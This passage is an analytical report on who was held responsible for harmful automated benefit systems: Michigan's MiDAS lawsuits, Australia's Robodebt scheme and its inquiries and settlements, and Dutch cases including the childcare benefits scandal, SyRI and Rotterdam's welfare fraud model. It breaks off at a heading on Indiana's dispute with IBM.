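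By 2021 Lawson had dismissed the case against all the officials except Moffett-Massey and Geskey, and he sent the claims about the forms to trial. He did not hold Moffett-Massey responsible for automatic adjudication, because she had inherited it and then stopped it. He also did not hold Geskey responsible for the logic trees, because Geskey had opposed them.

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on 15 June 2023 and gave both officials immunity. It now had evidence instead of allegations, and the evidence showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost ongoing benefits. The agency had accused them after their benefits ended and taken their money months or years later, following notices and a chance to appeal. No earlier case had clearly established that such a process was unlawful, and the court did not decide whether it was.

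The dissenting judge thought that claimants lost their rights on the day the agency declared them guilty of fraud and imposed the penalty. On that view, the questionnaire was their only advance warning, and a jury should have decided whether it was adequate. This seems closer to how the system worked. A right to appeal is little use to someone who doesn't know about the decision, and more than 90% of calls to the help line went unanswered.

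The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and thought that the undelivered letters and unanswered phones "may bring shame to the Agency". But section 1983 makes officials liable only for their own conduct, and nobody had linked those two failures to Moffett-Massey or Geskey. The ruling illustrates Thompson's problem of many hands, because the judges could identify what the agency had done wrong but could not attribute much of it to the two people still in the lawsuit.

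### $180,000 from the contractors, $20 million from the state

After the ruling, only FAST and CSG remained as defendants, and they settled with the four claimants for $180,000 before a jury heard the case. InsuranceNewsNet reports that both companies said they would clearly have won at trial, and that FAST said the claimants had conceded it was not responsible for any of the harm. The claimants' lawyers said their clients were pleased.

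In a separate lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022 allowed the claimants to seek damages directly from the state for violating the due process guarantee in Michigan's constitution. The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared the money.

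| | *Cahoo* | *Bauserman* |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | FAST and CSG | The state |
| Who received it | 4 people | About 3,000 people |
| Total | $180,000 | $20 million |
| Average, before any legal fees | $45,000 | About $6,700 |

The state paid more than 100 times as much as the contractors in total, but the contractors paid nearly seven times as much per person. Much of the difference in the totals comes from the number of people who could take part. In December 2020, Lawson refused to let *Cahoo* proceed as a class action. The agency's letters had gone astray in many different ways, and he reasoned that a court would have to determine separately whether each claimant had received notice.

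Another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, then tried to join the case and revive the class action, but the courts ruled that she was too late. Her lawyer said he had been "willing to sit back" while others pursued the case for "tens of thousands of people". At $45,000 each, a class of 3,000 would have cost the contractors $135 million, although a class settlement would surely have paid much less per person.

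Legal doctrine also favoured the claimants who sued the state. In *Bauserman* the agency was the defendant, so the claimants did not have to prove which official had approved a form or ignored a warning. In *Cahoo* the claimants had to show what each defendant had personally done and that the companies counted as state actors. Sovereign immunity kept the state out of *Cahoo*, and qualified immunity later removed the officials.

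The third reason is the agency's own conduct, which would justify a larger payment under almost any rule. The agency chose the policies, rejected CSG's safeguards and collected the penalties. According to the claimants' complaint, its contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. The contractors did not collect the penalties, and these rulings contain no evidence that their fees depended on how much fraud MiDAS found.

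Shared design probably played a smaller part. It gave FAST and CSG their best defence, which was that the agency had made the decisions, and conflicting testimony about who wrote the forms would have made a trial riskier for both sides. But Lawson held three times that a defendant does not escape liability merely because others contributed to the harm. If he had approved a class action, the contractors would have faced a far larger claim on the same evidence about who designed what.

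Both lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court divided fault between the state and its contractors. FAST and CSG paid roughly 1% of the combined total, and no court decided whether they should have borne much more. Announcing the final approval of the *Bauserman* settlement, the agency's director, Julia Dale, said that the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system" and that a replacement would be fully working in 2025.

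## Australia's Robodebt: responsibility lost inside one government

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, popularly known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

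In Michigan, the agency and its contractors could blame each other for the automatic fraud findings. In Australia, the federal Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed and ran Robodebt itself, with no outside developer. Even so, the inquiries into the scheme lasted until 2026 and disagreed about who was at fault. This suggests that the split between developer and deployer is not the main reason responsibility is hard to assign.

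Like Michigan's system, Robodebt applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so the EU AI Act would probably not cover it.

### How averaging produced debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often a single figure for the whole year. Robodebt's income averaging divided each total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, a method similar to Michigan's income spreading.

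Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | None | Full rate |
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She truthfully declared no income while claiming, but the system calculated that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income every fortnight. If that income would have reduced her benefit by A$400 a fortnight, she would owe A$5,200. The system could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$5,720.

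Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period, but few people who move on and off benefits do. Replying to the government's letter didn't necessarily help. The letter asked recipients to check the employer's name and the total, and the woman in the example would find both correct. If she confirmed them, the system would average the total and raise the debt. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme (a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence) says in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that the system gave no warning of this.

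Some debts came from a simpler fault, in which the system could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, much like the duplicated wage in the invented benefits case.

### Taking the compliance officer out

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted each recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

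Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, about fourteen times as many per year as before. Officers could not investigate each one, and the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so Human Services deliberately removed human oversight. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online version involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". AIhub adds that this departed from existing guidance on automated decisions from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

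Recipients now had to do the officer's work, and they owed the money unless they could disprove the averaged figure. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Human Services deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

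In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department, so it had good reason to expect that most people would end up with averaged debts. It still launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, according to its own figures, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

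### Two departments and one proposal

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the legislation behind it. Officials in each department could therefore see the legality of income averaging as partly the other's concern.

Social Services' own lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In a February 2015 memo, Human Services passed the warning to ministers and noted that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the memo on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and the legal changes together.

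A week later, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not use averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet paper and added a statement that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. The paper that reached a Cabinet committee on 25 March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The committee approved it.

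The deception only partly explains the approval. By the time the committee met, the same two Social Services officials knew that the scheme still used averaging. They had accepted Human Services' view that it was lawful, because compliance officers had long averaged income "as a last resort". Their deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, seems to have still believed that averaging had been dropped. Both departments approved the paper even though senior people in Social Services had different understandings of what it proposed.

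The "last resort" argument was weak, but both inquiries accepted that two Human Services officials honestly saw no difference in principle between the old practice and the new one. Under the old practice, though, an officer searched for better evidence before averaging a person's income, while Robodebt averaged it as soon as the person failed to supply any. The Royal Commission also found that before Robodebt, officers had averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

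Human Services had its own lawyers, but its compliance staff did not properly involve them. The Anti-Corruption Commission said those staff had a "profound ignorance of social security law" and that independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead in that form.

### Warnings that stayed in one place

Lawyers inside and outside government advised on averaging at least five times before the government gave it up.

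| Date | Advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers: averaging may not fit the law | The Cabinet paper omitted the problem |
| Early 2017 | A Social Services lawyer: averaging is permissible "as a last resort", with no statute or case cited | Social Services gave it to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz, in draft: averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
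| March 2019 | Government solicitors: averaging cannot prove the debt of a recipient who was suing | Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer: averages alone cannot prove a debt | The government conceded a second case |

The 2017 legal advice is the most suspect. By then newspapers were reporting many false debts, and the Ombudsman had opened an investigation. Social Services gave him the new advice but withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. Officials then told him, falsely, that Human Services had changed the scheme after 2014 to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission also found that someone had pressured the lawyer who wrote the new advice.

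In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Ombudsman was outside both departments but depended on one of them for the facts, so his report made the scheme harder to stop.

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme. Crikey (2023) reported that PwC received A$853,859 for a report it never delivered. A minister told parliament that PwC presented slides to the responsible minister in May 2017 and had a draft of about 93 pages ready but never sent it (Department of Social Services, *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*). PwC later promised to repay the money.

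The two inquiries differed over why PwC did not deliver the report. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had told PwC not to deliver it, to hide the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission demanded any record of such an instruction, but none of the eight documents PwC produced contained one. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell of corruption.

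A tribunal that hears benefit appeals had also ruled against averaging in a number of cases. Human Services corrected the individual debts but kept using averaging. It should have referred these rulings to Social Services, which could have appealed or accepted them, but Social Services took little interest until mid-2018. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn that challenges to averaging had succeeded.

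### The concession and the first settlement

In November 2019, the government settled a recipient's case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The minister for government services announced that month that the department would stop raising debts this way, and recipients began a class action the same day.

The government announced in 2020 that it would refund what it had collected on debts based on averaged income and cancel the rest. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and the court approved a payment of A$112 million in June 2021. The payments arrived in September 2022 and were similar to the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

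Justice Murphy, who approved that settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

### How the Royal Commission changed the compensation

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. Her inquiry published thousands of documents about what officials had known, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. Two recipients used them to challenge the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

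The new money was for a more serious legal claim, misfeasance in public office. To succeed, the victims would have had to show that officials acted unlawfully and knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the harm. This would have been difficult to prove against individuals, but Beach thought that if the victims proved it, holding the government liable for its employees would be "smooth sailing".

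The clearest advantage of having one organisation in charge is that victims have a single defendant. Human Services and Social Services could blame each other, but both were part of the government being sued, so no victim had to work out each department's share or risk finding that one could not pay. The confusion inside government still caused delays for victims. The second settlement was more than four times the size of the first, and it rested largely on documents the government had held all along.

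The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. It pays different people different amounts:

- People who repaid an averaged debt can choose a fixed A$1,750. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss.
- Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with limits of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for certain other distress. Aggravated damages have no cap.
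- People whose close relative or partner died can claim for their own resulting psychiatric illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.
- People who received a letter, but whose debt the government calculated from income details they supplied, get nothing.

About A$440 million remains after the litigation funder's A$35 million and other small deductions. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, put the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, which would make the average payment around A$3,500. Those claimants number fewer than a third of the people who received unlawful debts. The first settlement did not require registration, and objectors warned that some of the poorest victims would not realise they now had to register.

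Another objector complained that the compensation scheme "places victims in the position of proving harm" from a time when many could not afford a doctor. The criticism is fair, because Robodebt had wrongly made people prove their innocence. Beach noted that people who had repaid money could take the fixed sum without evidence. He thought it proportionate to ask the others for proof, because their losses were not self-evident and the fund should not pay unfounded claims. Any leftover money goes back to the government.

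In *New robodebt class action settlement* (October 2026), Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, expected fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028. It also promised that recipients would not have to report the payments as income.

### Two findings of corruption

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying the Royal Commission had already aired the issues. After hundreds of complaints, the NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, took over and published her findings on 11 March 2026.

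| Person | Role at the time | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Not corrupt |
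| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for social services | Not corrupt |

Both findings of corruption concern people who deceived another part of government, not the raising of unlawful debts as such. Kilgour accepted many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but held that "serious maladministration" is not necessarily corruption. In this investigation, whether conduct was corrupt depended on the person's honesty and good faith.

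The inquiries' sharpest disagreement was about Morrison. The Royal Commission reasoned that because he knew the scheme used averaging and had read in February that it needed legislation, he should have asked why when the March paper stated the opposite without explanation. Kilgour replied that departments often settle their differences while developing a proposal, and that ministers treated the final paper as a guarantee from the heads of both departments. Morrison was not a lawyer, the paper was one of 51 from his portfolio, and the committee worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. She thought that if he had asked, officials would probably have assured him that the scheme was lawful.

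That is a reasonable defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it describes a process in which ministers relied on department heads, who relied on officials who had misunderstood the law or misrepresented the scheme. In the circuit-board experiment, too, a second check helped less when the person making it relied on the first. Kilgour recognised that ministers answer to parliament for their departments even when they are not personally at fault. The Australian Government, by then led by the rival party, went further in its response to the Royal Commission and assigned "ultimate responsibility" to the former ministers.

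Kilgour lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, so she did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. The admissible evidence was limited partly because she had the power to compel witnesses to answer. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses lose the right to stay silent, and in return prosecutors cannot use their answers against them. Withnell and Wilson have both retired, so it is unclear what penalty they will face beyond damage to their reputations. The article also criticises the wider result, because a minister who can say "I was not advised" can escape responsibility for a policy he promoted.

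Victims and their advocates had complained of this before the findings came out. When the government announced the second settlement, Felicity Button, one of the victims, spoke of lasting mental illness and told reporters that "we can never compensate for that", according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Cassandra Goldie, who led the Australian Council of Social Service, objected that nobody responsible had been publicly held to account in a way that gave victims justice. The 2026 report partly answers her objection by naming two people and publishing the evidence. However, Kilgour held the hearings in private, so victims could not watch the people responsible answer questions in that investigation. She argued that public hearings could prejudice a later trial and unfairly damage people's reputations. She also argued that the law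 requires exceptional circumstances for public hearings, and that a referral from a royal commission did not qualify.

### The missing law on automated decisions

The government has made many of the internal changes that the Royal Commission wanted, including rules that address how the 2014 warning got lost. Officials told Kilgour that by February 2026 it had introduced rules requiring legal advice to accompany Cabinet proposals and a duty to help the Ombudsman. It had also completed most of a set of reforms for government lawyers that included a requirement for the two departments to disclose legal advice to each other where their work overlaps.

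Progress on regulating automation has been much slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language that they use automation, give them a clear route to review, and publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The report also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit such systems. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but accepting these two did not commit it to do more than consider the changes.

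The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports that a public consultation drew more than 40 submissions. In July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the task of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework still did not exist when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. Her bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, which found no government commitment to such safeguards. A bill from an independent MP is unlikely to pass without government support.

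## The Netherlands: childcare benefits, SyRI and Rotterdam's welfare model

The Australian government took years to establish who had known what about Robodebt, even though the scheme had no outside developer. During the 2010s the Netherlands ran three systems for detecting benefit fraud, each with a different builder. The tax authority used its own model to flag childcare benefit claims. A national law created SyRI, which pooled data from several agencies. The city of Rotterdam hired the consultancy Accenture to help build a machine-learning model and later took over development. A regulator fined the tax authority and a court struck down the SyRI law, but nobody seems to have been penalised over Rotterdam's model.

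### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, also pays childcare benefit. In the 2010s it wrongly demanded repayments from tens of thousands of parents, as *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination* recounts. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, so a family could owe tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

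One of the tools that selected parents for investigation was a risk-classification model trained on past cases. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand without seeing why the model had chosen them. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) notes that it remains unclear how large a role the model played in the scandal. The model could influence whom officials investigated, but the practice of reclaiming the whole benefit over a small fault came from how officials and the courts then read the law. That practice would also have ruined parents whom officials found in other ways.

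The model's use of nationality is better documented. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), the Dutch data protection authority, found three breaches by the tax authority. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality that it no longer needed, used applicants' nationality as a factor in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. According to the tax publisher Nextens, the tax authority's systems still listed 1.4 million people as dual nationals in 2018.

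The Dutch data protection authority imposed three fines totalling €2.75 million in late 2021. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the regulator first set each fine at €750,000, the maximum for its third category. It then raised two of them to €1 million, the maximum for the fourth, because the processing was discriminatory. In IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, says the unlawful use of an algorithm led to discrimination.

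A larger fine followed in April 2022. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of privacy penalties, records €3.7 million for the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, the tax authority's blacklist of people suspected of fraud or caught committing it. The list had no legal basis, contained incorrect data and was poorly secured. It covered at least 244,273 people between 2013 and 2020. Staff consulted it when assessing benefit claims and drawing up risk models, so a false entry could affect people who were not on the list.

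The regulator addressed the 2021 fine to the minister of finance, who is legally responsible for the tax authority's use of personal data. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, and Nextens asked whose money it was. None of it went to the parents, whose compensation came from a separate scheme. Under that scheme, the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim and more to those who could show larger losses. The two fines together would have paid the basic sum to 215 parents. Officials were still assessing the larger claims years later.

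The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has kept the tax authority under closer supervision since then. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), an internal ministry note, records a letter from the AP that arrived on 8 August 2025. The AP asked for a plan to test whether the tools that select people for checks comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. It set fairly demanding conditions. Selection may have serious consequences for someone only after "meaningful human intervention", it must not automatically trigger other serious consequences, and the person must be able to find out about it. In March 2026 the AP sent the state secretary *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), its reassessment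 of the tax authority's privacy staff and procedures.

### SyRI and the right to check

SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication. Municipalities and national agencies could ask the government to combine their data on the residents of a neighbourhood. The system compared the data with a risk model and reported the people who seemed likely to be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Several civil rights groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

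On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law governing SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A state may interfere with private life to fight fraud, but the interference has to be necessary and proportionate. The court weighed the law against transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the reason an agency collected it) and data minimisation (using no more than necessary), and found that it did not strike a fair balance. The blogger Bouter (2020), who considered the victory a sham in practice, quotes in translation the central finding that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

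The state had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI only compared data and did not learn. The claimants suspected otherwise and the judges could not check, so it is still uncertain whether SyRI was a simple rule-based system, like those in Michigan and Australia, or used machine learning. Nobody had to tell residents that the system had flagged them, so they could not correct a wrong address or an outdated income figure. No one could test whether the model singled out migrants or the poor, which was a real danger because officials used it in poor neighbourhoods.

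The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, so their case was much easier than *Cahoo*, in which each plaintiff had to trace a loss to a particular defendant. But nobody received compensation under the ruling. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

In July 2019 Rotterdam's council debated the use of SyRI in two neighbourhoods, Bloemhof and Hillesluis, and a majority wanted to continue. The mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, ended the project anyway because he doubted that it was lawful, according to a letter to the council from FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a union and a civil rights coalition. Meanwhile, another city department was using its own fraud model.

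### Who built Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam started its welfare model project in August 2016. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's draft final report, names the municipal departments for work and income and for research as joint clients. The contractors were Accenture and Hogeschool Rotterdam, a university of applied sciences. Together they built a machine-learning model that ranked welfare recipients by how likely they were to be receiving more than they were entitled to.

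The team trained the model on past investigations and counted a case as positive if the city had reclaimed money or had changed or ended the benefit. An honest mistake therefore counted the same as a deliberate lie. The team chose this definition because the records often did not show intent.

In 2017 the city tested the model by having investigators examine 151 recipients with high scores and 101 chosen at random. The investigators did not know which were which.

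| Result | High scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |

The report concluded that "the model works" and predicted savings of about €2 million a year. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the difference in the second probably is not. The team had asked for at least 300 investigations, but the steering group limited it to about 250. Even by the city's figures, about 90 of the 151 people with high scores went through an investigation that changed nothing.

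Everyone in the high-scoring group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with about 31% of the random group, and the report warned that the model could reinforce itself. People with high scores were also more likely to be leaving welfare for a job or a course (8% against 3%), so the city risked investigating people who were about to stop claiming.

The report named the work and income department as the final owner of the model and described the research department as merely a "facilitator". It also said that the managers who commissioned the project had little experience of such work and gave only limited direction. As a result, the project team, which included people from Accenture, made many of the decisions for which the city was responsible.

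The privacy assessment for the first phase hid this further. It stated that not many parties were involved, because the staff of Accenture and the university would work "as employees" of the city. It also stated that the data did not concern vulnerable people and that the profiles could not stigmatise anyone. These are odd answers for a fraud model about people on welfare. The assessment said all data would stay on city hardware, but the city's laptops were too weak. After consulting the privacy and security officers, the team moved the work to an Amazon server in Frankfurt through Accenture's cloud platform.

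### The auditors' criticism

Rotterdam took over development of its welfare fraud model in 2018, according to an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports that the Pulitzer Center republished. In April 2021 *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city had not properly organised responsibility for the model. Nobody had final responsibility for the city's algorithms as a whole, and their developers and users did not coordinate enough. The auditors could not trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the model, and people called in for a check could not find out what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that the model might be biased because it took low literacy into account, which can be a proxy for a migrant background.

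By then the city was both developer and deployer, and no outside party was withholding information, but its developers and users still did not talk enough. The 2018 report set out plans for a technical description of the model, updated after every retraining, and a legal document to go with each new list of names. Three years later, according to FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, the auditors found no documentation that explained how the model worked.

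The city accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations but did not stop using the model immediately. It argued that the algorithm never decided anything and that better selection spared other recipients an investigation. The two organisations replied that the GDPR already forbade the city to let a computer decide alone, so it deserved little credit for complying, and that sparing other recipients did not make it fair to treat one group with prejudice. The second reply is stronger, because an investigation is a burden even when it finds nothing. Lighthouse describes home visits in which investigators reportedly sorted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

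### What journalists found inside the model

Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, spent almost two years asking European governments for systems like this one, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of it instead. The journalists discovered that the file behind the charts contained the actual records, without names, so Braun and colleagues could run the 2020–21 model themselves.

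Rotterdam's welfare model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 variables on language, and caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance. It combined 500 small decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. On average, the city selected about 1,000 of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation each year.

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and compared the scores. They did the same with other characteristics.

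| Comparison | Likelihood of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch, all else equal | About 2.2 times as high |
| Women against men, all else equal | 1.25 times as high |
| People with money problems against people without, as found in the data | More than twice as high |
| Migrant mother against single Dutch man (constructed profiles) | More than 5 times as high |

The third row is a different kind of comparison, because people with money problems may differ in other ways that raise their scores. Parenthood shows how much such differences can matter. Parents made up about 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group, but the factor fell to 1.09 when the journalists changed only whether a person had a child.

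Age had the most influence on the model's scores, and young people scored highest. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample, because the city had mostly investigated people it already suspected. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

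These results do not prove that the model made more mistakes about women or migrants. The journalists did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not check whether higher-scoring groups had broken the rules more often. The profiles they constructed could also combine traits that rarely occur together. Rotterdam still accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

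Accounts differ on why the city stopped using the model in 2021. The Pulitzer Center cites a critical outside ethics review that the Dutch government had commissioned. The city told Lighthouse that it had changed the selection of variables four times and still could not remove the bias. The city's code contained a script for checking whether the model over-selected particular groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

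It is hard to say how much of the bias came from Accenture's work. The journalists tested a model that the city had retrained after Accenture's involvement ended, and only about 70% of its variables had been in the 2017–18 version. Accenture could fairly say that the city had since changed the model, while the city could say that it had inherited most of the design. A recipient called in for questioning in 2020 would have had trouble rebutting either argument.

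### Controllers and processors

The GDPR deals with part of this problem by giving organisations one of two roles. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller must have a legal basis for using the data, keep it accurate, assess serious risks in advance and be able to prove that it has done so. A processor has fewer duties, mainly to keep the data secure and follow the controller's documented instructions, and it must compensate people only if it breaches its duties. If it decides for itself what the data is used for, the law treats it as a controller. If both are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it.

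A company that only designs software and never handles the live data has neither role. The GDPR's recitals say that regulators should encourage such producers to consider privacy in their designs, but there is no penalty for those that don't.

These roles explain the fines on the tax authority well, but the SyRI case less so. The tax authority ran its own model and the minister was the controller, so the regulator had one clear party to fine and no supplier to consider. The SyRI claimants challenged a statute under a human rights treaty, which binds states, so the state would have been the defendant even if a private company had written all of SyRI's code.

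In Rotterdam, the roles suggest that the city was responsible. It chose the purpose, owned the model and held the data. It also treated Accenture's staff as its own employees, which made it even harder to regard Accenture as a separate party. In answers to parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Het gebruik van algoritmes door decentrale overheden* (2022), the interior minister likewise named Accenture as the supplier but said that the city was responsible for following the rules. Whether it had followed them was for the data protection authority or a court to decide.

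No such decision seems to have come, and no compensation scheme either. The regulator did have the power to act. Holla lists a €50,000 fine in December 2022, under the names of Rotterdam and the police, for using camera cars without first assessing the privacy risks. Probably few people knew they had a complaint. The minister said that when an algorithm leads to an investigation, the city must tell the person so and explain how the algorithm works. The auditors had found that people in Rotterdam could not get a proper view of this, and without documentation the city would have struggled to explain the model to anyone. The GDPR made it fairly clear who would have to answer for the model, but someone still had to raise the issue.

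The law may also have put too little pressure on the supplier. Accenture helped choose what the model learned from, and inexperienced managers could not really have controlled that through instructions. Under the GDPR, Accenture would probably have been held responsible for leaking the data, but probably not for building a model that rated people with poor Dutch as suspicious. The AI Act's duties on developers would cover some of that gap.

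### Registers and new rules

The minister also told parliament in March 2022 that the government was preparing a compulsory register of public-sector algorithms. The national register that opened that December was voluntary. The AI Act will separately require public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems. Rotterdam had already put its own register online, and it included the fraud model.

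A register helps only if agencies know which algorithms they are using. *Algoritmes getoetst*, the second study of government algorithms by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the national audit court), examined nine algorithms and found that six did not meet the court's basic requirements. The court deliberately included simple algorithms because they can affect people as much as complex ones.

Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* describes the second report by Rotterdam's auditors as considerably milder than the first. In October 2025 the city proposed changes to its rules on algorithms, citing the audit office's advice and the AI Act among its reasons (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). Gemeente Rotterdam's evaluation of the existing rules found that the procedure for handling councillors' questions and motions was clear on paper but sometimes difficult in practice. It attributed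 this to low awareness, algorithms that nobody had noticed, and fear within the organisation.

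## Medicaid and welfare systems in Indiana, Arkansas and Tennessee

Nobody seems to have sued over Rotterdam's model, so no court had to decide what the city and Accenture owed each other or the people they ranked. In Indiana, Arkansas and Tennessee, people who lost benefits sued over systems that outsiders had designed for the state, but in each case they sued the state and not the designer.

A state can sue its supplier for breach of contract, but benefit recipients normally cannot, because they are not parties to the contract. Due process requirements apply to the supplier only if a court treats the company as exercising state power, as a court did in Michigan. Of the three states, only Indiana also went to court against its supplier.

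### Indiana: the state against IBM

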